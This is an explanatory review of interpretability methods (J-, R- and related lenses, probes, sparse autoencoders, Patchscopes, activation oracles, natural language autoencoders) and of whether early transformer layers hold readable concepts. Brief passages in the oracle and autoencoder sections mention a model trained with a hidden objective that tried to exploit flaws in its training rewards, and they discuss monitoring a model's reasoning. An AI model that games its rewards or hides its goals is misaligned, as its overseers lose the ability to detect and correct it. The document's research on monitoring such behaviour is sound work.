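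Assembling tokens into a word also seems to make the original tokens harder to read. *From Tokens to Words* reports that an earlier paper, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), found that models "forget" the preceding tokens of a multi-token word or name but retain previous tokens when they process a single-token word. The input remains recoverable, so "forget" can only mean that the earlier tokens become less accessible.

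A vocabulary lens can only show single tokens, which is a problem when a model combines several tokens into one word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* lists "reticulum" among the multi-token sequences it recovered. As a model assembles this word, it replaces pieces that the lens can show with a representation of the whole word, which has no token. Even if the model has identified the word perfectly, a better readout of the same vector might still give only fragments.

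Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fit word assembly into a broader account of what layers do at different depths. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic for every model. They infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the token table.

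*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?* proposes that language models process text in four stages. The model first gathers local context and assembles words, then builds up features of their meaning. From about the middle layers, it turns these features into candidate next tokens, and in the last layers it suppresses the features that no longer help.

Attention patterns are evidence for the first stage. Attention heads in early layers focus on nearby tokens, and those in later layers attend more broadly. One head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. The last piece attends most strongly to the first, a pattern that did not appear with random tokens.

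For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Meanwhile, the logit lens spread its probability over many tokens until about the midpoint. The probes could therefore detect word meaning in layers where the lens gave no clear prediction, so a vague readout does not prove that a layer holds no meaning. But the rise in accuracy suggests that early layers are still computing that meaning.

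They also compared the layers' own vectors with CKA, the similarity measure that Gurnee and colleagues applied to J-lens directions. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the layers again fell into blocks. This comparison doesn't use a J-lens, so a faulty lens can't have produced the blocks. The result is only indirect evidence about Claude, because the models had at most 6.9 billion parameters. The later version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), still describes the four stages as a hypothesis.

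### Concepts that need several words

Changing "fourth" to "third" in the prompt "The colour of the planet fourth from the Sun is" does not change the vector at "Sun" before the first layer, so that vector can't show whether the prompt describes Mars or Earth.

Attention in the first layer can bring "planet" and "fourth" to that position, but the vector then holds them separately. An MLP block still has to respond to the combination by adding something that represents Mars. The first layer could in principle do this too, but the model may have to establish that "fourth" refers to the order of the planets before it can look up the planet. Later attention then has to carry the result to "is", where the model has to predict the colour.

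The prompt "The colour of Mars is" requires much less work. If "Mars" is a single token, the model starts with a vector for that word. The first MLP block could add "planet" or "red" without attention, although the model may need context to rule out the Roman god. Facts attached to one word are therefore a fairer test of a lens in the early layers. If the lens doesn't show "planet" at the position of "Mars", the reason can't be that attention hasn't yet combined several words.

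A multi-step calculation can take up much of a model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts in the first third of the model. Their ranks then improved together until about L71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

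The number 21 was probably missing from the readout at L20 because Claude had not yet computed it. Activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, pointed to the same depths for each step as the readouts did. The readouts alone could also mean that Claude had the numbers earlier in a form the lens couldn't read. "Spider" may be missing from early readouts for a different reason, since associating an animal with webs may take far fewer layers than adding two numbers.

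### Blending two countries

The experiment with blended country names measures the change near L38 without using the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. They replaced the country's starting vector with

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the starting vectors of countries A and B. At α = 0 the input is purely country B, and at α = 1 it is purely country A. They used 16 pairs of single-token country names and 40 sentences. For each combination, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the blended position in every layer.

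If h(α) is the recorded vector at one layer, its position between the two pure cases is

share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, by construction. The values in between show how the model treats a blend. If country A is China and the input is 70% France and 30% China, a share of about 0.3 means that the vector still reflects the proportions, while a share near 0 means that the model is treating the input as France.

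This share rose smoothly with α in the early layers. It switched sharply at about L38, and about as sharply in every later layer.

An appendix measures the sharpness of the response by its width, the change in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response would have a width of 0.8. The measured width was large in the early layers and fell steeply from about L21 to L42. If every layer narrowed it by the same proportion, the fall would be steepest at the start. The steep fall came later, which suggests that the model begins to process the input differently partway through. However, the change is spread over about a fifth of the model's depth and starts well before L38.

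An average share of 0.5 could mean that every vector is halfway between the countries, or that half are close to France and half close to China. To tell which, Gurnee and colleagues took the most ambiguous blend for each pair and looked at the shares for individual sentences. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. Around the middle of the model, the part of the vector in the J-space was mostly close to one country or the other, while the rest was often still in between. Somewhat deeper, both parts were close to one country or the other.

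The main result is good evidence of a real change in the model. The share depends only on the model's own vectors, so a faulty lens could not have caused its sharp switch.

The early layers could still have readable content. The share measures how a layer responds to an artificial blend, not whether a word could be read from the layer when the input is normal. An early layer could represent France in a readable form and still respond in proportion to a blend of France and China. The smooth response shows that early vectors distinguish the two countries. The experiment also concerns a word in the input, so it can't show when the model works out something that isn't stated there, such as "spider".

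In the J-lens readouts from the same experiment, neither country ranked highly in the earliest layers, even when the input was not a blend. An unblended vector still contained its country's identity, because it had come almost directly from that country's entry in the token table. The J-lens could read unblended countries a few layers later, but it could not read the most ambiguous blends until L38.

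The lens therefore misses something nameable at the very start of the model, and it can read some content just before L38. The current word is an exception to the explanation that early layers hold nothing nameable. It is still unclear whether those layers also hold concepts that the model has inferred.

### When concepts become separable

Researchers can look for such concepts without a lens by comparing texts that express a concept with texts that do not. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, did this for seven concepts in 35 models. The study measured how far apart the two groups' vectors were at each layer:

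S = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here m_A and m_B are the groups' average vectors. The denominator is the typical spread within a group, summed over all dimensions.

The separation was generally near zero in early layers. The main exceptions were concepts with strong cues in individual words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. In GPT-2 XL, credibility had a moderate peak at 19% of the model's depth and a much stronger one at 94%. Negation peaked at 27%, and the other five concepts peaked most strongly between about 40% and 55%.

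This broadly fits the contrast between "Mars" and "the planet fourth from the Sun", since concepts identifiable from individual words can separate early. But a direct test did not support the idea that early peaks simply reflect related words. The directions at those peaks were almost perpendicular to the words' starting vectors (cosine about 0.02) and no closer to them than the directions at later peaks were.

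Near-zero separation also doesn't prove that a concept is inaccessible. Suppose the two groups differ by 2 along one direction, where the spread within each group is 0.1. A linear classifier would separate them almost perfectly. But if the vectors also have 1,000 other dimensions, each with a spread of 1, the formula gives a separation of about 2/√1000, or 0.06. Henry acknowledges that the measure may not reflect how well a linear classifier would do.

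The second version of the paper, from August 2026, withdraws several claims made in the first version, from May, including that a concept changes from its early form to its later one in an abrupt phase transition. It drops this claim because a separate check found that the boundaries between peaks did not reliably coincide with turns in the concept's direction. The study therefore doesn't independently support a sharp boundary like the one near L38 in Claude.

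The first version also reported that concepts formed in a similar order in different models. The rank correlation between each model's order and the average order had a median of 0.473 and was positive in all 26 models. In the new analysis, the median is 0.05 and the correlation is positive in only 17 of 29 models. Choosing each concept's main peak by height alone raises the median to 0.43, so the result depends heavily on how one defines the depth at which a concept forms.

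The evidence that models use these early directions is also weak. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the direction for the order of events reduced the separation by 46.5% at a peak 17% of the way through the model, and by 77.5% at a peak halfway through. But this only shows that the edit changed the model's vectors. In a small behavioural test, edits at the peaks suppressed the concept in the output no more than matched control edits did. Credibility may be separable at 19% of the depth in GPT-2 XL, but we don't know whether the model uses it there, let alone whether it could report it.

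## Correcting the backward pass

Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda introduced the R-lens in August 2026 to find out whether the J-lens misses words that early vectors already contain. They suspected that errors build up as gradients pass back through dozens of layers, so the R-lens applies the J-lens formula to the same vectors but computes the matrix J_l with a modified backward pass.

### Relevance instead of slopes

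The modification comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that explains a network's output by dividing it among the inputs. A gradient, by contrast, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. LRP works backwards one layer at a time, and the shares must add up to the same total at every step, a property called relevance conservation.

The slope and the LRP coefficient can differ greatly. In the earlier tanh example, where h was always close to 3 or −3, the slope was only about 0.01. LRP attributes the whole output, tanh(3) ≈ 0.995, to h, so its coefficient is 0.995/3, or about 0.33, which is also the slope of the best linear fit.

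*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) sets out LRP rules for the parts of a transformer, and the R-lens uses three of them.

One rule holds the normalisation factor constant. Before each block, the model divides the vector by this factor, which measures the vector's size. Suppose an MLP block adds "Japan" whenever it receives the vector for "sushi". Making that vector 1% longer does not affect the block, because the normalisation shrinks it back. The ordinary gradient therefore gives the vector as a whole no credit for "Japan". Holding the factor constant restores this credit. The J-lens loses only part of the credit, because its Jacobians come from other texts and each one discards only the part of the "sushi" vector that points along that text's own vector.

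Another rule simplifies the activation function inside the MLP block. SiLU, a common one, multiplies each number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. The ordinary gradient accounts for how this factor changes with z, while the R-lens treats the factor as fixed, so the function only rescales each entry. At z = −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The R-lens uses the fixed factor of 0.22 instead, which gives the actual output when multiplied by −1.28.

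The last rule is for gated MLP blocks, which multiply two branches together. The gradient of a product credits each branch with the whole product, so it counts the product twice. The R-lens gives each branch half. Suppose that the gate branch has the value 2, which SiLU turns into 1.76, and the other branch has the value 1. The block's output is 1.76, and each method divides the credit as follows:

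| | Ordinary gradient times input | With the R-lens rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gate branch | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| Other branch | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Total | 3.94 | 1.76 |

Under these rules, multiplying a gated block's coefficients by its input gives exactly the block's output if the block has no constant offsets. This suits a lens, which multiplies its matrix by the whole vector rather than by a small change in it. The match becomes approximate when Blank and colleagues average the coefficients over many texts and apply the average to a new one. Ostrow and colleagues found that the J-lens favors directions that act alike across contexts, and the R-lens does too.

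Linear layers need no special rule, because their ordinary gradient already divides the output correctly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues have a rule for attention that treats the attention weights as constants. Blank and colleagues instead leave the gradient through attention unchanged, including through the normalisation inside it, so errors from attention can still build up in the R-lens.

The best evidence for the rules comes from comparisons with activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the real effects of patching with estimates from gradients and from relevance, using 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the relevance estimates. Relevance also did much better at the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which matters here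 because every early readout passes through blocks near the input. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

This was a single narrow task, and the estimates used coefficients from the prompt under study. Coefficients averaged over other texts could give much less accurate estimates.

### Models with many experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. Some models also have a shared expert that is always active. Blank and colleagues extend the rules to all the experts and treat the router's weights as constants. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It also has several parallel residual streams, and Blank and colleagues treat the coefficients that mix these streams as constants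 too.

They also multiply the shared expert's gradient by a constant, after trying several values. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that hosts the released lenses, gives this constant as 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, where it was part of the version with the best readouts. This departs from LRP because it gives the shared expert four times the credit for what it contributed. Tuning the constant also makes the comparison less fair, since Blank and colleagues did not tune the J-lens in the same way. The R-lens's advantage from tuning would be greater if they chose the constant using the prompts they later evaluated on. The released R-lens for the third MoE model, Qwen3.5-122B, uses only the three basic rules.

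### How the two lenses compare

Blank and colleagues tested both lenses on five of the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used, leaving out arithmetic. At each layer, they measured how often the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens.

The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest MoE model. In every other model it did better, both across all the layers and across the first half. Its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

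Something other than the number of layers must contribute to the R-lens's lead, so errors building up with each layer cannot be the full explanation. Among the eight models with released lenses, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 32 layers, but the R-lens had an advantage only in Qwen3.5-9B. Its lead was also larger in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, than in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which have 64. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other factor could be the tuned constant.

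The amount of fitting data may also matter. Both lenses used the same 25 prompts, and an earlier test on GPT-2 medium found that the J-lens needs far more data in early layers than in later ones. The R-lens removes some of the noisiest terms in the gradient, so its main benefit may be that it needs less data. Refitting the J-lens on 1,000 prompts would show how much of the gap between the two lenses remains.

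The individual examples are striking:

| Word or text | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Appears at layer 2 | Appears at layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "The athlete Michael" | "basketball" | Appears at layer 4 | Appears at layer 20 |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | Ranks first near layer 5 | Ranks below 1,000th |
| "aganst" (a misspelling) | "against" | Ranks first at layer 4 | Never appears at that word |
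| A brief mention of Albert Einstein | "physicists" | In the top ten around layers 6 to 17 | Not in the top ten |

The models with released lenses have 32 to 64 layers, so layer 5 is no deeper than about L16 in any of them. The J-lens's early readouts in these models contained many fragments such as "euw" and "zinho". The R-lens returned far fewer fragments and often gave the current word or a closely related one instead. After "color" it gave the Chinese for "of colour", and after "fourth" it gave "fifth".

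The J-lens misses "Italy" and "physicists" completely, but these are exceptions. Most concepts that the R-lens finds in early layers appear in the J-lens at later layers, so Blank and colleagues recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer.

### Other tests and a later lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, from a separate group, uses the R-lens to look for concepts that take several words, such as "black hole". A lens supplies clues to the first word, the model completes them into candidate phrases, and the method ranks the candidates against the vector. On 2,400 multi-step prompts, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 54.5% of the time with the R-lens and 36.6% with the J-lens, averaged over five models.

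This supports the claim that the R-lens gives better readouts, but it provides little evidence about early layers, because the tests covered only the middle ones. The lead was 17.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 15.3 points in the 70-billion-parameter one, so it didn't grow with size here.

Nearly all of the gain came from finding the right phrase. With that phrase added to the candidates, the R-lens ranked it in the top ten 90% of the time and the J-lens 89%. The better readouts brought little extra control over the model's answer. When the researchers swapped one concept's direction for another's, the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one dropped out in about 41% of trials with the R-lens and 40% with the J-lens.

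The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced later in 2026, combines relevance rules with a different kind of average. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, they sort each layer's vectors into eight clusters and average the Jacobians within each cluster. They then add the eight matrices with weights that can be negative, which lets them cancel out clusters that give incoherent readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer. Yan and colleagues also changed the average, by keeping only the strongest position pairs, but they did not change the derivative.

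Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights using questions with a known intermediate concept, such as the heart in "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" The J-lens and the R-lens don't use known intermediate concepts. A lens trained to show these concepts provides slightly weaker evidence that a layer contains them, although it can't learn much with only eight weights per layer.

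*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the J++-lens to look for traces of hidden behaviours in the weights of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The J++-lens ranked words naming the behaviour higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. Qwen3.5-4B is the smallest ordinary model with a released R-lens, so it is apparently the one in which the R-lens had no advantage. The gain may therefore come from the clusters rather than the relevance rules, though decoding changes in weights is a different task from reading a layer's vectors.

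### Is there something to read?

Gurnee and colleagues had left open the possibility that early layers contain nothing nameable that a linear method can find and the model uses. Blank and colleagues call this "clearly false" because the R-lens works there. Their examples are hard to reconcile with completely empty early layers. The R-lens is linear apart from the final normalisation, and it ranked the word "Italy" first near layer 5. But a readout does not show whether the model uses "Italy" at that depth, or even whether the vector already contains it.

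A lens readout may include concepts that the vector doesn't hold, because the lens matrix summarises all the later layers and can reproduce some of what they add. If later layers usually respond to "sushi" by adding "Japan", the matrix will map the "sushi" vector towards "Japan". The readout could then include "Japan" at layer 2 even if the vector held only "sushi". The R-lens is more prone to this than the J-lens, because relevance credits a vector with everything that later layers add in response to it, while a true derivative measures only the effect of a small change to the vector.

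"Japan" first appeared at layer 2, however, which suggests that the first layers also contribute. If the matrix alone produced the word, "Japan" should already rank high at the input, where the vector holds only the current word and perhaps its position. This is not conclusive, because each layer has its own matrix and the one at the input may be worse.

To test whether the models use these directions, Blank and colleagues ran an ablation on 30 multi-step questions. They removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt and sampled eight answers per question before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction from every layer reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. In most models, this also held when they edited only the first half of the layers. The effect was especially strong in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

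This is the best evidence that the R-lens finds something the model depends on. The second-to-last token is often not the word that identifies the concept. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", that token is "originated", so the model must have carried information about sushi or Japan to that position. But the first half of a model extends past L38, so the damage could come from layers where the J-lens may also work. The R-lens direction for "Japan" may also overlap with the representation of "sushi", so removing it could hurt the answer even if the model had not yet identified the country.

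The two smaller MoE models, which appear from the released lenses to be Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, are evidence against the claim. In these models, ablating the R-lens directions in only the first half of the layers did not have this larger effect. Yet in that same half of Qwen3.5-122B, the R-lens had found more of the right concepts than the J-lens. A lens can therefore produce better early readouts without finding directions that matter more to the answer.

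Two further measurements on Qwen3.6-27B also fail to distinguish the early R-lens directions. The next MLP block amplified R-lens and J-lens directions by similar amounts throughout the model. The similarities between layers still formed bands, but with the R-lens there were two or three instead of four or five. In a reply to the post, Viswanath asked whether attention spreads R-lens directions across positions more strongly than J-lens ones. If it does, that would be better evidence that the rest of the model uses the R-lens directions.

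Blank and colleagues also used linear probes to estimate how early a lens could be expected to work. They trained each probe to tell apart ten items of one kind, such as ten famous athletes, and found the first layer where it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens first succeeded much closer to this layer than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it succeeded earlier than the probe, so the probe's layer is not a strict limit, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. A probe can also tell Michael Jordan from another athlete by his name alone, so its success doesn't show that the vector represents basketball.

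All five examples in the table depend on a fact about a word or name that the model has just read, or on its spelling. None requires the model to combine several words, as "the planet fourth from the Sun" does. Some of the early readouts that Blank and colleagues quote from that prompt, such as "fifth" after "fourth", are associations with single words. They also quote a Chinese phrase from layer 6 meaning "what is this?", which suggests that the model had registered a question, not that it had found the answer.

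The scores for multi-step questions don't settle this either, because the set mixes both kinds of prompt. In the sushi question, one word is enough to suggest the intermediate concept, "Japan". If the R-lens's early successes came only from prompts like that one, the early layers of these models would hold facts about individual words that the J-lens misses. But those layers could still lack the concepts that a model has to put together from several words, which matter most for monitoring its reasoning.

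## Readers that do not depend on the final layer

The corrected lenses all translate an early vector by estimating what the later layers would do with it, and the estimate gets worse the further the layer is from the output. Other methods avoid the output matrix. Some learn what a layer holds from examples recorded at that layer, while others give the vector to a language model, which generates a written description of it.

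### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen. To look for "spider" at L20, the researcher collects descriptions of spiders and of other animals, records the vectors at L20, and adjusts a set of weights w and an offset b until

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for spiders and close to 0 for other animals. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula refers to later layers, so distance from the output does not matter.

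Probes have worked best in early layers. They detected the meaning of ambiguous words while the logit lens still gave no clear prediction, and Blank and colleagues used them to estimate how early the R-lens could work. The method is also older than the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks' internal vectors, but cautions that finding information there does not settle what one may conclude from it.

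A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If every spider description in the training set mentions webs, the probe may only detect the word "web". The researcher can check this by training on some descriptions ("spins webs") and testing on others that share no telling words with them ("has eight legs and fangs"). Testing on new texts is essential in any case, because a probe that reads a vector with 4,096 entries can almost always fit any labelling of 4,000 texts perfectly, even a random one.

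The model may also never use what the probe detects. A probe also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this limitation to all methods with a fixed set of concepts. For example, a probe could confirm that the model has identified a spider only if someone had thought to test for one.

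### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds its own list of things to detect. It approximates a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

Each dictionary entry is called a feature. The direction kᵢ detects feature i, vᵢ is the direction the feature contributes to the sum, and f sets most responses to zero. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping only a few features active at once. One SAE for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional vector.

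Training an SAE requires only vectors from the layer it reads, so an SAE can be as good at L10 as at L90. But its features come without names. To label one, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of texts, gather the passages that activate the feature most, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, the passages include "My strongest childhood memories are" and "One of the most rewarding aspects of my career", and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions".

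Such labels can be poor. An early project labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in this way, then had a language model predict each neuron's activity from its label. Only about 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1. SAE features are supposed to be easier to name than neurons, but Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

Labelling features by their inputs suits early layers because little processing separates the text from the feature. The passages that activate a feature are likely to share something simple, such as a word or a topic. The alternative is to label a feature by the words it promotes, usually by applying the logit lens to vᵢ. In an early layer, this has the same problem as applying the lens to the layer's activations, since almost the whole model lies between the feature and the output.

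### Query Lens

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) labels features by what activates them and by how they affect the output. For the input label, it uses the Jacobian from the model's input to the feature's layer to work out which replacements for the current token would activate the feature most. For the output label, it passes vᵢ through the Jacobian from the feature's layer to the output, much as the J-lens does with a whole vector. This adds the feature's indirect effects through later layers, which the logit lens ignores.

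The researchers scored each side against the model's real behaviour. For the input score, they took the tokens that activate a feature most in real text and measured what share of them appear in the method's top 25. For the output score, they turned the feature up, took the 25 tokens that rose most, and measured what share of those appear in the method's top 25.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the input side scored 21.7%, compared with 1.9% for a logit-lens equivalent. The output side gained far less, scoring 9.4% compared with 8.3%. Input labels got worse in later layers, and output labels got worse in earlier ones.

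A separate test on the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B gives output scores at four depths:

| Layer | Logit lens | With indirect effects | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (about L27) | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 (L50) | 3.8% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 (about L65) | 15.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 (about L85) | 18.3% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

Relative variance is the share of a feature's average squared effect that disappears when one averages the effect over contexts. Averaging leaves about a third of the typical effect at L27 (√0.11 ≈ 0.33) and about nine-tenths at L85. Ostrow and colleagues' theory allows for this kind of cancellation, which grows with distance from the output, at least in one small model.

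Cancellation may not be the only problem. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler correction that leaves out interactions among the later layers. It made the estimate steadier, cutting the relative variance at L27 to 0.32. But the labels did not improve, and the output score stayed at 4.6%, perhaps because the omitted interactions mattered too.

Some early features are easy to read. At layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, the input side of one feature returned "measles", "pox" and "polio", and the feature did respond to passages about measles in the United States and polio in India. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the output side of another feature returned "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests", while the logit lens gave mostly fragments such as "stru" and "gie".

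These are selected examples, and they concern words or topics that are obvious from the text. The input score also favours features tied to the current token. A feature for an inferred spider might become active at "has" in the spider prompt, but a reader could not work out the feature's meaning from the word "has". Query Lens therefore makes early features easier to name, but it does not show that early layers infer anything.

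Knowing what activates a feature also doesn't reveal what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) labelled the inputs and outputs of SAE features separately. Where both labels were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that features with clear input labels may have weak or unexpected effects. Some features may have no suitable word for either their input or their output. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can direct the next layer's attention without matching any recognisable token.

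### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses a model to generate a description of one of its own vectors. The researcher writes a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "France: a country in Europe. Violin: a musical instrument. x:", and replaces the model's vector at "x" with the one being studied. The model then continues the text, ideally with a description of what the vector represents.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, applied it to the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna-13B, a 40-layer model. The model described the country when given vectors from the first few layers at "Wales". It described the royal title when the vectors came from slightly deeper layers, and Diana herself by about layer 6 (L15).

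The word "Wales" alone doesn't identify Diana, so the vector must already have held information from the earlier words. This result goes further than the R-lens examples, which concern single words. But the prompt contained the full name, so the result shows a model putting a name together, not inferring something unstated.

Unlike a probe, Patchscopes passes the vector through the model's layers again, and those layers can add information that the vector didn't contain. For example, if an early vector holds only "sushi", the model could infer "Japan" while generating its description. The description would be correct about sushi, but it would wrongly suggest that the early layer had already represented "Japan".

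### Trained question-answerers

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can describe inserted vectors to some degree without being trained to, but that training works substantially better. An activation oracle is a copy of the model, given a little extra training, that takes in a vector and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?"

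*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the oracle's usual training tasks, which are answering questions about a hidden instruction that the original model had received, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the tokens before or after the vector's position. Researchers know the right answers for these tasks but not for questions like "What is the model secretly planning?", so the oracle has to generalise to those from easier questions.

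Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also produced confident but invented answers. When asked to explain the model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Such inventions are harder to spot because the question itself gives the oracle material for a plausible answer.

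The tests covered no early layers, where an oracle could mislead in another way. An oracle that learns to recover the preceding tokens might recover "spins webs" from an early vector and then infer "spider" itself. In one test, some oracles, after training on two or three million passages, tried to reproduce the earlier text instead of answering the question.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a vector without being given a question. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor estimates the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when this estimate is close to the original vector.

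The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector and h̄ is the average vector. An FVE of 0 means the rebuilt vector is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective does not require the descriptions to make sense. Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so both parts first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. The finished descriptions seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

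Edited descriptions can also be used to change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words and reconstructed a state from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's actual state changed the rhyme about half of the time.

But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that FVE compares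 vectors and does not measure whether a description is true.

All of these results come from middle or later layers. The three main Claude NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Another NLA read a layer just before the midpoint of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its descriptions mentioned the model's attempts to exploit flaws in its training rewards, while those from NLAs at the two-thirds point mentioned only specific habits. Even within the range where NLAs work, whether a concept is readable can depend on the layer.

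This approach will probably have problems in early layers. The standard reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one under study, so for layer 5 it would have only five layers to process a whole paragraph. A high FVE would also be less informative, because if the current token accounted for 70% of the variance, a description that only identified that token could score 0.7. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it could add its own conclusions, as Patchscopes can.

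### Concepts that the model cannot report

NLAs sometimes reveal information that a model doesn't readily report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this at layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The model had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight vectors than when given the text itself.

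An independent experiment on Llama-3.3-70B connects this with the J-space. A researcher built vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "loneliness" at layer 53 of 80 (about L66) and split each into the part along the 2,000 strongest J-lens directions and the remainder. The researcher then added each part separately to the model's state at equal strength. When asked about an injected thought, the model named the concept in 80% of trials with the J-lens part and in none with the remainder. The NLA named the concept every time with either part.

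Adding the remainder still made the concept's word far more likely in neutral text. However, the researcher chose the cut-off of 2,000 after trying others. With a cut-off of 200, the model named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the J-lens part. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a fixed boundary between what the model can and can't report.

The result also doesn't concern early layers. Both parts were at L66 and differed in direction. The NLA read directions that the J-lens gives little weight, in a layer where Gurnee and colleagues would expect their lens to work. The NLA might still fail at L20. The researcher had also put the concepts into the vectors, so the result can't show whether an early layer would contain them naturally. A relevant test would be to train an NLA at about layer 16 of the same model and use prompts where the model has to infer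 the concept.

### Lenses for phrases

The template lens is closer to a vocabulary lens, but it replaces the output matrix with a stored direction for each word or phrase at each layer. It ranks these entries by the cosine between their directions and the vector being read. The version in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,174 entries for Qwen3.6-27B, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand". It covers all 64 layers, so it can be applied to early ones, but it comes with no accuracy figures for any layer.

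It can also show an answer before the model has computed it, for the same reason that a lens built by regression can. If texts about Mars often go on to mention "red", a vector that represents Mars may match the direction for "red" before the model has looked up the colour.

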